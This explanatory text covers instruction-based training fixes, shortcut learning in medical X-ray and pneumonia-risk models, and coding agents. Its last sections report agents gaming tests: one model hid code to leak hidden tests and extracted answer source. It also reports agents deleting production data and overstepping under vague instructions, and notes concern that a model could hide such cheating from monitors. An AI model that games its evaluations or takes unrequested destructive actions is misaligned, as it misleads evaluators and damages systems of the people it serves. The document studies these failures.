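"You always speak in Spanish" works as an inoculation prompt because the model can already speak Spanish and connects the word with the language. Tan and colleagues tested this by creating a new connection. They first trained a small model to answer in Spanish when the prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". Then they fine-tuned it on Spanish answers in capitals, with one of these prompts in front. "You are Bob" inoculated against Spanish about as well as "You always speak in Spanish" did, but it had no such effect on a model that hadn't first learned from examples to connect Bob with Spanish. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals.

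Descriptions fail when a model lacks the preparation to act on them. Riché and colleagues tried inoculation prompts in three cases where a prompt could not bring out the unwanted behaviour.

- The training answers were in French, in a cipher that the model couldn't yet write. The researchers wanted it to learn the French without the cipher.
- The unwanted behaviour was hate speech, which the model refused to produce even when asked.
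- The model had no training in following instructions and responded to them unreliably.

Inoculation prompts were among the weakest methods in all three. The method that worked was to train a small set of extra weights on examples of the unwanted behaviour, attach them to the model during the main training, and remove them afterwards. This lets the designer show the model the unwanted behaviour without naming it. The method still left some trade-off between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one.

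The same dependence on earlier learning explains how a narrow set of examples can have such broad effects. According to *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), emergent misalignment occurs only if a model already has representations that connect insecure code with other kinds of bad behaviour. Without them, training on 6,000 flawed programs would teach the model only to write flawed programs.

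A short instruction can therefore do what thousands of examples can't, but mainly by selecting among rules that pretraining has already made easy to express. This is the rule-following problem in practice, since words determine a rule only for a reader who has learned to use them in the same way. Language models have learned most ordinary words well enough for instructions to help a great deal. Fine-tuning can still turn familiar words into a trigger, as it did in the model that called itself Hitler after an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. Anyone who relies on a description in training therefore needs to test how the model responds to it afterwards, including when the wording changes or the description is absent. Such testing can't fill the gaps left by an instruction that was vague to begin with.

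## Medical models and coding agents in use

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the data, the competing rules or the wording, so they could usually tell what had caused a model's behaviour. In hospitals and companies, the inputs and consequences are real, but there is rarely a control. When a model does badly at a new hospital, the cause may be the rule it learned, a different mix of patients, other scanners or different labelling habits. Known failures are also a biased sample, because someone had to look for them or be harmed by them. Field cases can therefore show that a problem arises without anyone planting it, but not how common it is. They are most informative when researchers follow them up with a small experiment.

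### X-rays that identify the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained models on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the models on new X-rays from both places and on 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

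The network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals but only 0.815 in Indiana. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, therefore does well on the combined test. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in that test come from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other images come from NIH, so this rule correctly ranks about 73% of the pairs made up of one pneumonia image and one other image. Another 25% or so are ties, which count half, for a total AUC of about 0.86, in line with the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

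Within a single hospital, this cue can't help rank patients. The combined network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on NIH images, about the same as networks trained at each hospital alone (0.802 and 0.750).

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital. Pneumonia made up 5% of every set, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

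| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on the ordinary held-out test. It's less certain that the network also became worse elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence intervals for the last row and the balanced row overlap (0.552–0.730 and 0.645–0.819). With the original data, the combined network scored higher in Indiana than the networks trained on one hospital, which scored 0.725 and 0.756. The clearest problem was that the held-out test made the network look far better than it was.

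A separate network could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, with over 99.9% accuracy for NIH and Mount Sinai. One cue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image each identified it with at least 95% confidence.

Using one hospital's data doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so recognizing the department could help a model predict it. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through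 the images by hand.

More X-rays from the same two hospitals would not remove the shortcut. Because the hospitals' pneumonia rates differ, a rule that uses both the lungs and the hospital's identity fits the combined examples better than one that uses only the lungs. This is misspecification by the test in the first section, even if every label is right. The labels were also not uniform, since Mount Sinai's labelling program counted an X-ray as positive when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. This probably accounts for part of the difference in rates.

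### COVID-19 models that read the markers

Early in the pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. Many had taken their positive and negative images from entirely separate sources, so a network could label every image correctly just by recognising its source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020) rebuilt such a network using 408 positive images, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH.

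DeGrave and colleagues report that their network's AUC was 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources as its training data but 0.76 on images from Valencia in Spain, so it lost about half of its advantage over guessing. They then trained on the Valencia images, expecting fewer shortcuts because both classes came from one region. The AUC still fell from 0.995 on Valencia images to 0.70 on the first collection.

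They tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better at the new hospitals. The gap also didn't close when they counted Valencia images as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, which should have helped if the drop came from infected patients whose lungs looked normal.

To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues mapped which parts of each image most influenced the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left/right markers, the image edges and the shoulders. The researchers then edited the images to test these cues. In one example, they replaced the marker on a COVID-positive X-ray with one from a negative X-ray, and the network's odds of COVID-19 fell from about 22,000:1 to 79:1. The output was still strongly positive, so the marker was not the only cue. Swapping markers changed the output much more than swapping random patches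 of the same size, so editing alone did not explain the effect. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image raised the network's odds of COVID-19.

A good result at a new hospital would not have shown that the network avoided shortcuts. Features such as the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam are recognisable everywhere, so a shortcut based on them can work in several hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the network's performance came from signs of the disease.

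The work appeared in a journal in 2021. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, warned that such models could cause misdiagnoses if hospitals adopted them. There is little sign that this happened. Imaging Technology News reported that several hospitals had installed one of the models, COVID-Net, possibly only for research, and quoted DeGrave as saying that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent".

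Both X-ray studies examined networks that are now old, so their figures don't show how often medical models in use in 2026 rely on such cues. Newer studies that only measure a drop in accuracy don't show this either. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of patients from one institution, the second collected over a longer period. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second. A shortcut could cause such a drop, but so could changes in the patients or the disease.

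### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a mid-1990s project in the United States that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is based on a weighted sum of the patient's features. A less accurate program that produced readable rules had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it.

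The pattern was real because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. Suppose 20% of the patients with asthma would die at home but only 5% die in intensive care, compared with 11% of other patients. The hospital needs the 20% figure to decide whom to send home, but the records contain only the 5%. The task is therefore misspecified even though the labels are accurate.

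Unlike the X-ray networks, this model might pass a test at every new hospital, because doctors elsewhere would also treat these patients urgently. To learn how the patients fare without urgent treatment, researchers would have to send some of them home at random, which would be unethical.

The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data, but they couldn't see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received more intensive treatment, for example, a network would have rated them as low-risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same pattern but let them find the weight for asthma and change it. As with the COVID-19 networks, no patient was reported harmed, because somebody found the problem first.

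Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a readable model that was also accurate. It computes the risk of death $p$ from

$$g(p) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $g$ is a fixed rescaling, each $f_j$ is a curve for one feature such as age, and each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of features. A doctor can inspect every curve as a graph. Using 46 features of 14,199 patients, the model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a standard method that is hard to read. It also learned that asthma lowers the risk, and an expert can delete that term or redraw it.

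Here a single sentence, "asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous", corrects what thousands of examples taught wrongly, but only because the model has a separate term for asthma and doctors recognised the pattern as absurd. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same problem with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which also lowered the predicted risk, but they left those for further investigation. Deleting the asthma feature and retraining may not be enough, because the data also record wheezing, from which a new model could recover part of the asthma pattern.

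### Scoring an agent on its results

A coding agent is a language model that can run commands and edit files through a connected program. Its user gives it a written task, so it has the explicit description that the medical models lacked. However, developers and evaluators often score an agent with an automatic test of the result.

A test that checks only the final files gives the same score to every sequence of actions that produces passing files. An agent asked to repair a program can pass by finding and correcting the fault, or by obtaining the hidden tests and writing code that does nothing but return the expected answers.

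Whether this makes the task underspecified or misspecified depends on how the honest method scores. If an agent can solve every task honestly, cheating scores no higher and the task is only underspecified. If it can solve 60% of harder tasks honestly and pass another 30% by cheating, cheating where necessary raises its score from 60% to 90%. Training on that score would favour cheating, so the task is misspecified. As tasks get harder, a missing instruction can therefore become an incentive to cheat, even though the test stays the same.

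METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* defines this as the time a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer.

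| How METR treated runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

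METR's definition of cheating includes using methods that a task forbids, so gaps in the instructions can't explain every case. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and the general prompt can affect how often a model cheats. Because METR tested a finished model, its results don't show whether training had rewarded cheating.

Cheating can also do damage outside the test. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's incident report.

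METR was partly reassured that the misbehaviour was easy to see, since OpenAI's monitoring would probably also catch worse tendencies. If a later model showed much less of it, METR might worry more, because the model could have either stopped cheating or become better at hiding it. Finding out which would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

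### Instructions that leave out the target

Agents can also do harm while trying to follow an instruction. In 2026, an agent at the company PocketOS was reportedly working on a test system when it deleted the production database and its backups. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to an instruction that did not limit the work to the test system. But the agent also had permission to delete production data, so the wording was not the only cause.

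Ji and colleagues built UnderspecBench in July 2026 to isolate the effect of wording. It has 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or rolling back a release, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, 2,208 in total. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how precisely they identify the target (four levels), and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect shared systems. All 32 versions of a task have the same computer environment and correct action. A program compares the files and services before and after each run to check whether the agent changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary, which Ji and colleagues call overstepping.

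They tested three models in three agent programs, with no person approving individual actions.

| Agent program and model | Acted correctly | Overstepped | Overstepped, as a share of runs with an action | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
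| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

The range in the fourth column, 55.8% to 67.8%, is a share of only the runs in which the agent acted, though the paper's abstract gives it as a share of all runs. DeepSeek-v4 acted most often, so it had both the most correct runs and the most overstepping. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first.

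How precisely the instruction named the target mattered most. When it named the target exactly, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and 9.6% hit a wrong target. With the vaguest wording, such as "the old one" where several objects fit, 8.6% were correct and 75.1% hit a wrong target. If four branches fit the description equally well, an agent that picks one will be wrong three times in four, however well it guesses, so it has to find more information or ask. With the vaguest targets, the most cautious agent still acted in 36.4% of runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in 81.3%.

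Vague wording about the action did less harm, because an agent can often infer the action once the target is clear. The agents acted almost as often when warned that a mistake would affect shared systems (64.0% of runs) as when the damage would stay contained (65.5%). They asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but not as the possible damage grew.

These rates come from a test designed to be difficult, so they don't predict how often agents damage real systems. Ji and colleagues credit only one safe action per task, though another may sometimes be defensible. Two of the three models are small, and stronger models might do better. In ordinary use, a person may also have to approve risky commands, but it is unclear how much protection that gives. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of such requests, which may be because most are harmless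 or because users have stopped reading them.

### Whether asking helps

UnderspecBench counts an agent's questions, but nobody answers them. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (February 2026) used a simulated user. They took long tasks from three existing benchmarks and deleted one or two details from the instructions, such as the goal, a limit, the location of the data or some background. For example, "List top customers" leaves unclear whether to rank them by revenue or by number of orders. The simulated user was another language model, which had the complete instructions and answered only questions about the deleted details.

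MCP-Atlas tests agents on using connected software tools, TheAgentCompany on office work in a simulated firm, and SWE-Bench Pro on fixing real bugs in code. The table shows the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark and model | Complete instructions | Details deleted | Details deleted, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
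| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 | 61.5% | 33.8% | 40.3% | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.7% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

Performance dropped after details were deleted partly because of how the tasks were selected. For MCP-Atlas, Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that three reference models, including the two in the table, had solved with complete instructions. They then chose 100 shortened versions, including 50 on which agents had failed in every trial run. The size of the drop is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much an ordinary omission lowers performance.

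The gain from asking questions varied widely. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points. Gemini 3 Flash asked nothing there and gained nothing, which suggests that GPT-5.2 improved because of the answers and not just because it tried again. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked questions in most attempts but gained only 6.5 points. Many questions were poor, for instance because they combined several questions in one.

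The answer to a useful question, like the label requested in the experiment with waterbirds and land birds, rules out interpretations that the original information allowed. But questions also take up the user's time. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to help or that the user was very busy. In 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy one 124. The average share of each task completed rose by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 points with the busy one, so the model gained about two thirds of the benefit with fewer than half as many questions.

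An agent has to notice that a detail is missing before it can ask for it. Pu and colleagues found that agents could have more trouble when a detail was replaced with a vague phrase such as "the file" than when it was deleted, because they often made a confident wrong assumption instead of asking. The simulated user could supply every missing detail, but a person who asks an agent to delete "the old branch" may not know that there are three, or may not have decided which one to keep.
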